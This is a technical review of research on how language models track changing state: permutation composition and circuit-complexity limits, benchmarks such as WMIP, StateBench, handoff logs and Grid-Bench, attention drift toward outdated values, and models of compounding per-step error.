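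Mouseli and Moayedi's task has no objects in boxes, so their results don't show whether the removal mark still causes errors when a model reasons. None of these studies includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Researchers without access to such models' internals can't examine their activations, but they can still run the tests with the hat, the pill and the peach, which need only a text prompt.

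## Long operation logs and the limits of a single pass

The models in the box and swap experiments combine the relevant operations only at the end, in one pass through their layers. Complexity theory gives a reason to think that this can't work for every history, however well the models are trained. The argument concerns objects that keep changing places.

### Three swaps of five balls

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a text that describes swapping balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. In the table, numbers are places in a row and letters are balls.

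| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap 4 and 2 | C | D | E | B | A |

Ball E ends up in place 3. If the first two swaps came in the opposite order, it would end up in place 1.

A rearrangement of this kind is a *permutation*, and five places allow 120 of them. Doing one permutation after another gives a single permutation, called their *composition*. For example, the first two swaps together move the ball in place 1 to place 5, the ball in place 5 to place 3, and the ball in place 3 to place 1, whichever balls those are. The order of the swaps matters but their grouping doesn't, so a solver can combine swaps from the middle of a history without knowing the beginning.

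Other tasks contain the same problem. Assignments in a computer program can rearrange the values of five variables in any way. Merrill and colleagues prove that chess moves can do the same with five pieces, at least when the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares.

### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, makes one pass through its layers for each token it produces, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. Suppose each layer can merge neighbouring permutations in pairs. Eight swaps become four permutations after one layer, two after the next and one after the third. A history of *n* swaps then needs about log₂ *n* layers. Since a model has a fixed number of layers, some histories are too long for it to process in one pass.

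Many problems have a shortcut that could get around this. The final position of a light switch depends only on whether the number of flips was odd or even, so a solver can count the flips all at once and ignore their order. Tracking five shuffled objects may or may not allow a similar shortcut.

Theorists describe this limit using two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if their size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and their gates can test whether at least *k* of their inputs are 1. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows at most logarithmically with input length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as any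 problem in NC¹, so if that task is in TC⁰, all of NC¹ is too. Therefore, if NC¹ contains even one problem outside TC⁰, no such transformer can track five shuffled objects through histories of every length in a single pass.

Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody had proved it by early November 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), published that month, still treats it as an assumption. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), from June, lists the kind of lower bound that a proof would need as one of the central open problems of circuit complexity. The question may not stay open for long. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November, that OpenAI and Anthropic have since proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue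 of P ≠ NP. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, the argument against transformers would fail, although a fixed-depth solution might still be too hard for them to learn.

The argument rules out a method that works for all lengths, but not one that works for a particular length. Eleven rounds of pairwise merging are enough for 2,048 swaps, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers. The argument also applies only to five or more objects. Li et al. explain that with three objects, a fixed-depth circuit can find the final arrangement by counting. Something else must therefore have caused GPT-4o to do no better than chance when it had to follow a ball under three cups without writing anything down.

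Merrill and colleagues mainly studied state-space models such as Mamba. These models are an alternative to the transformer, and they seem well suited to state tracking because they carry a summary forward from word to word. The paper proves that the common versions have the same limit as transformers. In its experiments, neither design learned to compose longer and longer sequences of permutations with a fixed number of layers, but an older recurrent network learned to do it with a single layer. A recurrent network repeats the same calculation at every word, so it gets more steps when the text is longer.

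### What written steps add, and what they cost

In reasoning mode, each token a transformer writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the number of passes grows with the length of the answer. Applying one more swap to an arrangement already written down takes a fixed amount of work, so the limit on a single pass no longer applies. But the written work has to grow with the history. A hundred swaps of five balls take 500 letters if the model writes out every arrangement.

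*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference writing out the steps makes. In each item, three people start with 5 to 20 points each and then gain, lose or give points to one another, and the model must give one person's final total. For example, Leo starts with 15, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, so the answer is 12. The main version allows 16 tokens of output and accepts exactly one number. Another version of the same 60 items allows 512 tokens and asks the model to think step by step and put the answer on the last line.

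Across 18 models, accuracy was 84.9% on separate questions with a single update and 31.7% on the main items, which have three to seven updates. When the models wrote out their steps, accuracy on the main items rose to 88.0%. Most of that gain came from the instruction to write steps, not from the larger output allowance. The table gives the number of correct answers for some models. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off.

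| Model | 3–7 updates (of 60) | 10–100 updates (of 140) | 3–7 updates, written steps (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 20 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 5 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 0 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 2 | 19 |

The low Claude scores are weak evidence about state tracking because Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit the 16-token limit on all 140 of the longer items. It probably began to write out steps despite the instruction. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 scores are better evidence. These models got most of the short items right but only about one in seven of the longer ones, and no model got more than 10% right on items with 50 or more updates.

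The complexity argument can't explain these failures, because the answer is a sum. The order of the updates doesn't matter, and a fixed-depth circuit can add up a list of any length. Hou and colleagues also included control items in which no operation affected the person in question, so the right answer was the starting value. Nine models, most of them small, which they ran locally, gave a single number in 95 of these cases when asked about one person, and 86 of those numbers were wrong. So these models failed to preserve unchanged values as well as to add up changes. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, got 53 of 60 control items right, but only 4 of 60 when the updates affected the people it had to report on.

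### What small models learn from shuffled objects

Li et al. trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on permutations directly, to see what method they would arrive at. The models read sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and had to give the arrangement after each one. There were four candidate methods:

- The model applies one permutation per layer, from left to right, so 100 permutations need at least 100 layers.
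- It finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, which is possible with three objects.
- It merges neighbouring permutations in pairs, so seven rounds are enough for 100.
- It works out early whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and finds the rest by merging.

Each method would leave a different pattern in the model's activations. With pairwise merging, for example, the number of permutations combined at a position should double with each layer. Li et al. looked for these patterns by training probes on every layer and by copying activations between runs. All the models that learned the task fitted one of the two merging methods. None showed signs of applying the permutations one at a time, and none learned the fixed-depth shortcut that exists for three objects.

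With pairwise merging, most of the model's intermediate results summarize how a stretch of the history would change any arrangement, rather than giving a state. The actual arrangement appears only once a summary reaches back to the beginning. Tang and colleagues found that the model also does without a running record in the boxes task, but there it retrieves the operations on one box when the question comes.

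Changing only the order of the training examples could change which of the two methods a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn plain merging if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the odd-or-even method if they had not. Training models on odd and even first made them more likely to learn the odd-or-even method. Plain merging usually worked better on longer sequences, but both methods failed abruptly at lengths not far beyond those used in training.

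The final training of these models covered only this task and supplied the correct arrangement after every permutation. Li et al. leave open whether a language model uses the same methods on situations described in ordinary language.

### Overwriting, adding and swapping

Swaps are an extreme case, and most updates in a log are simpler. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* separates updates by difficulty in a test called StateBench. Each problem has 2 to 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments. The test starts from a sequence that contains swaps and replaces them with easier updates at the same points, so the four versions of the sequence differ in little besides the type of update.

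| Type of update | Example | Typical share of steps where a change would affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the starting value | x = 4, again x = 4 | 8% |
| Overwrites with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | 8% |
| Changes the value it finds | x = x + 5 | 76% |
| Swaps two variables | x and y trade values | 75% |

The last column shows a median, which accounts for much of the difference in difficulty. When updates overwrite earlier values, as in the stories about tidying a room, only the last assignment to a variable matters. When updates build on earlier values, as in the shell game, a mistake at almost any step carries through to the end.

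The newest results on this question also come from StateBench. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the first two types, but on the other two they fell to chance level somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. StateBench did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

The same study proves that an idealised transformer can handle the first three types in one pass at any length, and only swaps are beyond it, provided TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. But the models also failed on additions, which this limit doesn't explain. Since these are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps, even swaps should be possible for them in principle. The more likely obstacle is the amount they have to write and the errors that accumulate along the way. The study reports no output limits for these runs, so some of the failures may be answers that were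 cut off.

StateBench's designers trained transformers with 275 million parameters on the benchmark, but the models didn't fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths. Li et al.'s models, which were no larger in the main experiments, did learn them. A likely reason is that StateBench's training examples give only the final values, while Li et al. supplied the arrangement after every permutation. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, learned the swaps from the same StateBench examples, and one version kept working up to roughly ten times the training length.

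### Old values of the right variable

Weaker models still make errors on plain overwriting, which strong models handle easily. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines which wrong answers models give. In its basic test, a text assigns a variable one value after another among unrelated lines, and the model is then asked for the current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect when nothing was overwritten and got worse as the number of old values increased, even in texts of equal length. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values from elsewhere in the text.

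Larger models can handle more overwrites before they make mistakes. GPT-4o and open models with about 70 billion parameters still made mistakes after 64 old values. They answered correctly on every 320-line text without overwrites, so the length of the text was not the problem. GPT-4o made seven errors in this test, each time giving one of the two most recent old values. With 256 old values, it gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it reasoned briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini (probably Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the study used elsewhere) got all 36 right.

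Multiple-choice questions can hide how often a model's errors come from using outdated information. On an existing test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate on open and multiple-choice questions, but 82.1% of its wrong open answers were old preferences, compared with 29.4% of its wrong multiple-choice answers.

Mentioning an old value again can make a model more likely to answer with it, even if the text says that the value no longer applies. Guo and colleagues wrote conversations in which someone changes a preference, such as a learning style, and later mentions the old one as a past preference. Moving that remark closer to the question, without changing its wording, raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave the old preference from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old preference in either case.

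Reasoning models also did well when they had to act on the updates. Given the full history in 24 purchasing and scheduling scenarios with changing constraints, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. They gave no usable answer on the rest.

### 2,048 handoffs between 16 slots

Models from the same makers do much worse when updates depend on one another. To test this, Guo and colleagues wrote logs of a warehouse or a software build system with 16 slots, each holding one item. A handoff lists two to four slots and moves the item in each slot to the next one listed, with the last item going to the first slot. If it lists S10, S09, S13 and S01, for example, the item in S13 goes to S01 and the item in S01 goes to S10. Some handoffs have no effect because the log marks them as aborted or as belonging to a test environment.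 After 2,048 operations, the model has to name the item in one slot without using tools.

Each of the 40 logs also came as a snapshot of the final contents, with the same question.

| Model | Full log, correct | Full log, wrong | Full log, no answer | Snapshot, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 31 | 0 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 13 | 9 | 40 of 40 |

Both models understood the question and could read off an answer, so they must have gone wrong in working out the state. They did better than guessing, which would give two or three correct answers in 40. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the limit of 128,000 tokens before answering in nine cases, and it was right in 18 of the other 31, or 58%. Guo and colleagues didn't test GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on these logs.

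Writing out every step takes many tokens on a log this long. A full record of all 16 slots after every operation would contain 32,768 entries, which leaves fewer than four tokens for each. Skipping the operations that have no effect would shorten it, but six of the nine unfinished responses had started such a record. The 31 finished responses all describe a method that needs fewer tokens, which is to start from the slot in the question and go backwards through the log, following only the item that ended up there. Even so, half of them took more than 43,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol never used more than 35,000, less than any finished response from Claude Opus 4.8, which may partly explain why it did worse.

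A solver that gets one move wrong follows the wrong item from then on. In a log that Guo and colleagues checked line by line, Claude Opus 4.8 traced the item correctly through 210 moves, back to operation 514, where it stayed at S08 instead of going to S14. If the rest of the log has moves at the same rate, the complete trace would have about 280. If errors are independent, a solver needs to get 99.8% of such moves right to score 58%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score corresponds to getting about 99.5% right.

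Small follow-up tests suggest that the hard part is finding the next relevant line. GPT-5.6 Sol got none of four pilot logs right. It got all four right when Guo and colleagues removed every operation that didn't affect the answer, and again when they left those operations in place but marked them as cancelled. They planned to repeat this on the 40 main logs, but their credit with the service ran out after 18 responses, all correct. GPT-5.6 Sol also got all four pilot logs right when given an accurate list of the slots' contents, inserted before the last 512 operations.

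In another version, some handoffs take effect only when a later line confirms them. Claude Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 of these logs right, compared with 16 of 17 in the plain version, where every operation takes effect on its own line. The difference could be due to chance. All these logs had 1,024 lines, and the score of 16 out of 17 suggests that the plain version becomes much easier at half the length.

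### Why an old value can win

Guo and colleagues call the proposed cause of old-value errors *attention drift*. When a transformer is about to answer, its attention heads give every earlier position a score and turn the scores into shares that add up to one. In a simplified model with a single layer, the chance of copying a value equals its share. If the current value has score *s*₀ and the *k* old values have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, then

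*P*(current) = exp(*s*₀/*T*) / [exp(*s*₀/*T*) + exp(*s*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*s*ₖ/*T*)]

where *T* is a constant that sets how sharply the shares respond to the scores. Suppose that all the old values have the same score and the current one is ahead by 2*T*. It gets 88% of the attention against one old value, 51% against seven and 10% against 64. Nothing has happened to the current value in the meantime. It is still in the text with the same score, but it has more competition.

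The latest value doesn't always get the highest attention score. Many transformers encode distance by rotating the vectors they compare, which makes the effect of distance on the score rise and fall like a sum of waves. A value closer to the question can therefore score lower than one further away.

If this account is right, the model should still have the current value available when it gives an old one. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer, at the point where the model answers. When the model gave an old value, the probes gave the current value, one of 21 possible values, an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3% to 6%. The current value was only slightly harder to read than when the model answered correctly.

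The attention measurements support this. In Qwen2.5-7B, old values' share of the combined attention to old and current values was 19.4 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones, after adjusting for length. Guo and colleagues found that attention shifted towards old values in five models when conversations contained conflicting updates, compared with conversations that didn't. The shift also occurred when the answer was right, so it doesn't always produce an error.

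### Changing the attention

A correlation between attention and errors doesn't show which causes which, so Guo and colleagues also intervened. To remove the competition from old values, they copied 120 overwrite prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had failed and changed the earlier assignments to belong to other variables. They then moved parts of the model's internal state from the successful run on each copy into the failed run on the original. Replacing what the attention heads use to match the old values closed about half of the gap in score between the right answer and the old one. Doing the same for the current value widened the gap. The model failed because the old values matched too strongly, even though its internal state already contained the information needed to find the current value.

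In Pythia-160M, a model small enough to test head by head, switching off the attention heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the errors, while switching off random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. Correcting how the model matched the latest update fixed 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

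The most direct test raises the attention scores of the current value and lowers those of the old values just before the answer. The table shows the accuracy on conversations about preferences and, for comparison, the effect of restating the current value before the question.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Current value restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
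| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

In the first five models, the size of the adjustment varied with the prompt. Changing random heads or random positions helped less, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy, so the improvement depended on where the attention went. The two larger Qwen models got a fixed adjustment, which had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-14B. The strength of the adjustment or the choice of heads may be the reason, but the explanation still lacks support in the largest model of the group. The method is also of limited use as a repair, because a separate program has to find the current value first, and that program could simply report the value.

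The interventions cover open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues couldn't examine GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 in this way, and those models' errors on the handoff logs are weak evidence of the same cause. After hundreds of moves among 16 slots, nearly every item has been in every slot, so almost any wrong answer would look like an old-value error. This is why it means little that all 13 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.8 named an item that had been in the slot earlier. The tasks also differ, because the overwrite test only requires the model to select the current value from the text, while in the handoff logs no line shows which item is in the slot now, so the model has to follow the item through the moves and can't just attend to the right line.

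## Predicting a whole grid after a series of changes

In the handoff log tests, a model had to name the item in only one slot, so it could follow that item and ignore most of the rest. Grid-Bench, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, removes this shortcut by requiring every value in a grid of about 250 cells after up to 64 events.

Current models can do very well on spatial tests when they only have to report one detail. In Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a model reads a description of 10 to 200 movements and rotations of a board and the particles on it, then answers a single question, such as which way one particle is facing. GPT-5 scored 74% and GPT-5.4 scored 99%. Snorkel AI has archived the benchmark.

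### A piece and a new obstacle

A Grid-Bench prompt lists the occupied cells of the starting grid, the rules and the events. The model must return all the occupied cells of the final grid. In a small example, a piece starts in row 3, column 0, with rows numbered from zero at the top.

| Event | Piece afterwards | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Move the piece right | row 3, column 1 | It moves one cell |
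| Put an obstacle in row 1, column 1 | row 3, column 1 | The piece stays where it is |
| Move the piece up, by at most two cells | row 2, column 1 | The new obstacle blocks the second cell |

Three cells differ between the first grid and the last. The piece has left one and arrived in another, and a third now holds the obstacle. The cell in row 3, column 1 was empty at the start and at the end, so it counts as unchanged even though it held the piece in between. A solver that did not account for the obstacle on the last move would put the piece in row 1, column 1 and get two cells wrong.

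### Eight operations

Each history repeats one of eight operations. The examples below show one event on a line of five cells, where 0 is an empty cell.

| Operation | What one event does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | Replaces one value with another near a given cell | 0 1 1 2 0 | 0 3 3 2 0 |
| Reflect | Mirrors the contents of a box | 1 0 2 3 0 | 1 0 3 2 0 |
| Stencil | Adds neighbouring values to each cell near a given cell, and keeps the remainder after division by 4 | 1 2 0 3 0 | 1 3 1 3 0 |
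| Mix | Does a similar sum on occupied cells within a few steps of a given cell | 1 2 0 3 1 | 1 1 0 3 1 |
| Relabel | Gives a connected patch of equal values a new value | 1 1 0 1 2 | 2 2 0 1 2 |
| Layer | Grows or erodes a patch by one layer | 0 1 1 0 2 | 1 1 1 1 2 |
| Move | Moves all pieces of one value until something blocks them or they reach a step limit | 1 1 0 0 2 | 0 0 1 1 2 |
| Compress | Slides all values to one edge and merges equal neighbours | 2 2 4 4 0 | 4 8 0 0 0 |

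Simple assignments that set a single cell, like the obstacle in the example, appear between these operations. They make up about a fifth of the events in most histories, but 30% in Move and half in Compress.

The grids have two, three or four dimensions, with 16 × 16, 6 × 6 × 7 and 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 cells. Xu and colleagues generated eight histories for each operation and shape, 192 in all. They asked about each history after 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 events. Each question was a separate request that started from the original grid. A second, independently written program matched the simulator on every reference grid.

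### From one event to 64

The table shows how many of the 192 grids each model got completely right. The last column covers only the 64-event test and counts answers that were empty or didn't describe a valid grid.

| Model | 0 events | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | No valid grid at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 192 | 183 | 145 | 87 | 57 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 192 | 137 | 91 | 61 | 35 | 14 | 134 |
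| GPT-5.4 Mini | 191 | 69 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 41 |
| GLM-5 | 191 | 96 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 192 | 148 | 33 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 188 | 150 | 31 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 55 |

With no events, the models only had to copy out the starting grid, and they did so almost perfectly, so their later failures don't come from misreading the list of cells or being unable to write one. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of correct grids fell from 95% after one event to 13% after 64. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 started slightly ahead of Claude 5 Sonnet but got only about a third as many grids right after eight events.

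Claude 5 Sonnet's decline is partly due to unfinished output. It returned 58 valid grids out of 192 after 64 events, and the number of failed answers rose steeply as the series got longer, which suggests that many requests reached the 128,000-token limit or the two-hour time limit. A record of all 256 cells after each of 64 events has 16,384 entries, so the token limit allows fewer than eight tokens per entry. That is about twice the allowance in the 2,048-step logs, but here the model also has to use those tokens to work out the values.

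Claude 5 Sonnet got 14 of the 58 grids it finished completely right (24%), compared with 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Claude probably finished the easier items, so this difference doesn't show that it is more accurate. Twelve of its 14 correct grids came from Relabel, and the solution grids for the 58 items it finished were emptier than average.

Xu and colleagues collected the answers in September 2026 and didn't test GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The closest result for newer models comes from *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code that builds three-dimensional worlds where one event causes the next. In one of its tasks, scores for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their short-task scores when the chain of events had 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex tool. Writing a program that produces events differs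 from predicting a grid, so these results don't show how either model would do on Grid-Bench.

### Why some operations last longer

The next table shows the total number of correct grids after 8, 16, 32 and 64 events combined, with 96 items for each operation. The last column gives the highest score among the other four models.

| Operation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
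| Relabel | 79 | 57 | 26 |
| Compress | 63 | 29 | 11 |
| Move | 41 | 31 | 10 |
| Paint | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| Reflect | 29 | 14 | 4 |
| Stencil | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Mix | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| Layer | 17 | 11 | 2 |

Relabel was the easiest operation for every model. It resembles plain overwriting, because the instruction states the new value and the old one matters only for finding the patch. Most patches also kept their shape, because the generator avoided merging them. Only 54 of 1,248 recolourings gave a patch the same value as an adjacent one. In Stencil and Mix, each new value is a sum of several old ones, so an error in one cell can spread to its neighbours at the next event.

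Compress histories contain fewer operations than most other histories of the same length. After 64 events, they contain 32 compressions and 32 single-cell assignments, while most others contain 52 operations and 12 assignments.

Accuracy also fell when each operation changed more cells. In extra two-dimensional Mix histories, GPT-5.6 Sol got five of eight grids right after 64 events when each operation changed about 4 cells. It got none right when operations changed 8 or 20 cells on average.

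More dimensions made the task harder even though the number of cells hardly changed. After one event, GPT-5.6 Sol got 62, 60 and 61 of 64 grids right in two, three and four dimensions. After 16 events, it got 49, 21 and 17. A cell has 3.75 neighbours on average in the two-dimensional grid and 6 in the four-dimensional one, so sums and patches involve more cells. Specifying a position also takes four numbers instead of two. These two changes occur together, so the results don't show which one causes the difficulty.

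A solver cannot do well by ignoring the early events. Xu and colleagues wrote a program that carried out every assignment but only the operations in the second half of the history. It produced the correct grid for three of the 192 longest histories, all three from Relabel.

### Cells that should change and cells that should not

After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had almost the same number of correct grids. But on the 84 items where both returned a valid but wrong grid, the median number of wrong cells was 14 for Kimi K2.5 and 67 for MiniMax M2.5. At 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every Move and every Layer item, with a median of 9.5 wrong cells on Move and 103 on Layer. One likely reason for the larger errors on Layer is that a mistake there changes the outline of a patch, and later growth starts from the wrong outline.

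The table gives the percentage of changed and unchanged cells that the models got right, averaged over valid grids.

| Model | Changed, 16 events | Unchanged, 16 events | Changed, 64 events | Unchanged, 64 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3 | 99.0 | 73.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 92.7 | 98.6 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68.0 | 89.4 | 39.6 | 73.1 |
| GLM-5 | 66.6 | 88.4 | 46.2 | 76.0 |
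| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 90.3 | 31.8 | 77.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 46.3 | 75.4 | 30.1 | 73.2 |

With 16 or more events, every model was more accurate on unchanged cells than on changed ones. A tendency to repeat old values would have this effect. But the models also got many unchanged cells wrong, even though copying the starting grid would have given the right values. After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 11% of the unchanged cells wrong, and the four weakest models got about a quarter wrong.

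These errors aren't all failures of persistence, because some of the cells changed along the way, like the one the piece passed through in the example. An answer from GPT-5.4 Mini after a single Layer event shows a clearer failure of persistence. It made every required change correctly but left out an occupied cell that the event hadn't touched.

After 64 events, most wrong grids from every model had errors in both groups, which is almost unavoidable when a typical grid has dozens of wrong cells. The percentages are more informative, and for GPT-5.6 Sol they imply that about two thirds of the wrong cells should have changed.

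GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better than copying the starting grid. After 64 events, it got 81.6% of cells right, compared with 51.0% for copying, and it beat copying on 180 of its 191 valid grids. MiniMax M2.5 got 52.4% right, compared with 50.9% for copying, and beat copying on fewer than half of its valid grids. An empty grid would have scored about 49% in both cases.

### A constant chance of error

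Reports of such declines often summarise them with a single number. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, assumed that a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer after *N* steps is then

*P*(correct after *N* steps) = *p*ᴺ

The same assumptions give the length at which accuracy falls to a chosen level *s*, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived:

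*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Accuracy falls to 50% after 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and after 693 steps when *p* is 0.999, so a small improvement on single steps can make much longer tasks possible.

Chapra and colleagues fitted *p* to five older models on three tasks with 5 to 50 steps. The models had to write out the state after every step. One task rotates a 3 × 3 grid, shifts its rows and swaps its corners. Another updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. The third adds alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new tie can imply others. The table compares the accuracy predicted by the formula with the observed accuracy in four cases, each based on 40 items per length.

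| Model and task | Fitted *p* | 5 steps: formula, observed | 20 steps: formula, observed | 50 steps: formula, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, variables | 0.987 | 94%, 98% | 77%, 68% | 52%, 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, grid | 0.930 | 70%, 65% | 23%, 10% | 3%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grid | 0.929 | 69%, 58% | 23%, 8% | 3%, 10% |
| DeepSeek chat model, variables | 0.955 | 79%, 38% | 40%, 53% | 10%, 13% |

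The formula clearly does not fit the DeepSeek model, although Chapra and colleagues write that it fits every case. The model did better after 20 steps than after five, which no constant error rate can produce. Errors can also cancel out on the 3 × 3 grid. About a fifth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct final grids came after a mistake in its written steps.

The alliances were much harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 35% right after five steps and 5% after ten, and the other models got nothing right beyond five. At 15 steps, Claude got none of 20 items right, whether or not it was told to restate all the agents' beliefs after every step. Labeling each agent's position raised its score to 20%.

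### The formula on Grid-Bench

GPT-5.6 Sol got 183 of 192 grids right after one event, so *p* is about 0.953. The formula gives a 50% horizon of 14 events, and the observed accuracy did fall below 50% between 8 and 16 events.

| Events | *p*ᴺ | If assignments never fail | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| 16 | 46% | 56% | 45% |
| 32 | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 64 | 5% | 10% | 13% |

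The formula is almost exact at 16 events but predicts well under half the observed accuracy at 64. Some of the difference arises because the first event is always one of the eight operations, so *p* measures success on those, while many later events only set one cell. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes two error rates for such cases, one for the few steps that carry most of the risk and one for the rest. The third column of the table applies this idea by assuming that the model never gets a single-cell assignment wrong.

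The differences between operations explain more of the gap. Suppose that a solver gets 99% of single events right with one operation and 91% with another, and that half of the histories use each operation. At a constant rate of 95%, the average of the two, 44% of histories would be correct after 16 events and 4% after 64. With the two separate rates, the figures are 54% and 26%. After 64 events, nearly all histories with the harder operation have failed, so almost all the correct ones use the easier operation. GPT-5.6 Sol's results follow this pattern, since 24 of its 25 correct grids after 64 events came from Relabel and Compress.

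A mix of operations should also have put the observed accuracy above the formula at 16 events, but it was slightly below, probably because error rates within an operation rose as histories grew. In Paint, GPT-5.6 Sol got 22 of 24 grids right after eight events. At the same per-event error rate, it should have got about 37 of 48 right after 16 and 32 events combined, and 12 of 24 after 64. It got 15 and none. The rising error rate and the mix of operations push the average in opposite directions, so the close match at 16 events is partly a coincidence.

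Chance could also account for much of either difference. The estimate of *p* is based on nine wrong answers, so the true error rate on single events could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. With error rates in that range, the prediction for 64 events could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 27%.

The formula does not fit Claude 5 Sonnet's results. Based on the model's score of 137 out of 192 after one event, it predicts 13 correct grids after eight events, but the model produced 91. Hard operations alone probably don't explain this. In 51 of the 192 histories, Claude 5 Sonnet failed a shorter version but got a longer one right, although the longer one contained all the same events. It may have worked less carefully on short items, since it was prompted to deliberate concisely and most of its wrong one-event grids had no more than five wrong cells.

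### What correlated errors do

Chapra and colleagues treat *p*ᴺ as an optimistic limit because a mistake corrupts everything after it and so makes further mistakes more likely. This argument doesn't work well for exact match, because an answer with one mistake has usually failed already and more mistakes can't lower its score.

For the same average error rate, more answers are correct when errors occur together. Suppose a solver gets 5% of all events wrong. If the errors are independent, 4% of 64-event histories contain no errors. If the solver instead misreads the rules in 5% of histories, gets every event in those wrong and makes no other mistakes, 95% of histories are correct.

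Accuracy falls below *p*ᴺ when the error rate rises even without earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from the influence of earlier mistakes. They had models keep a running total, adding one number from a list at each turn, and replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that answered directly were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct. Incorrect earlier answers reduced their accuracy further, and also reduced the accuracy of much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3. The incorrect answers did not affect Qwen3 models in reasoning mode.

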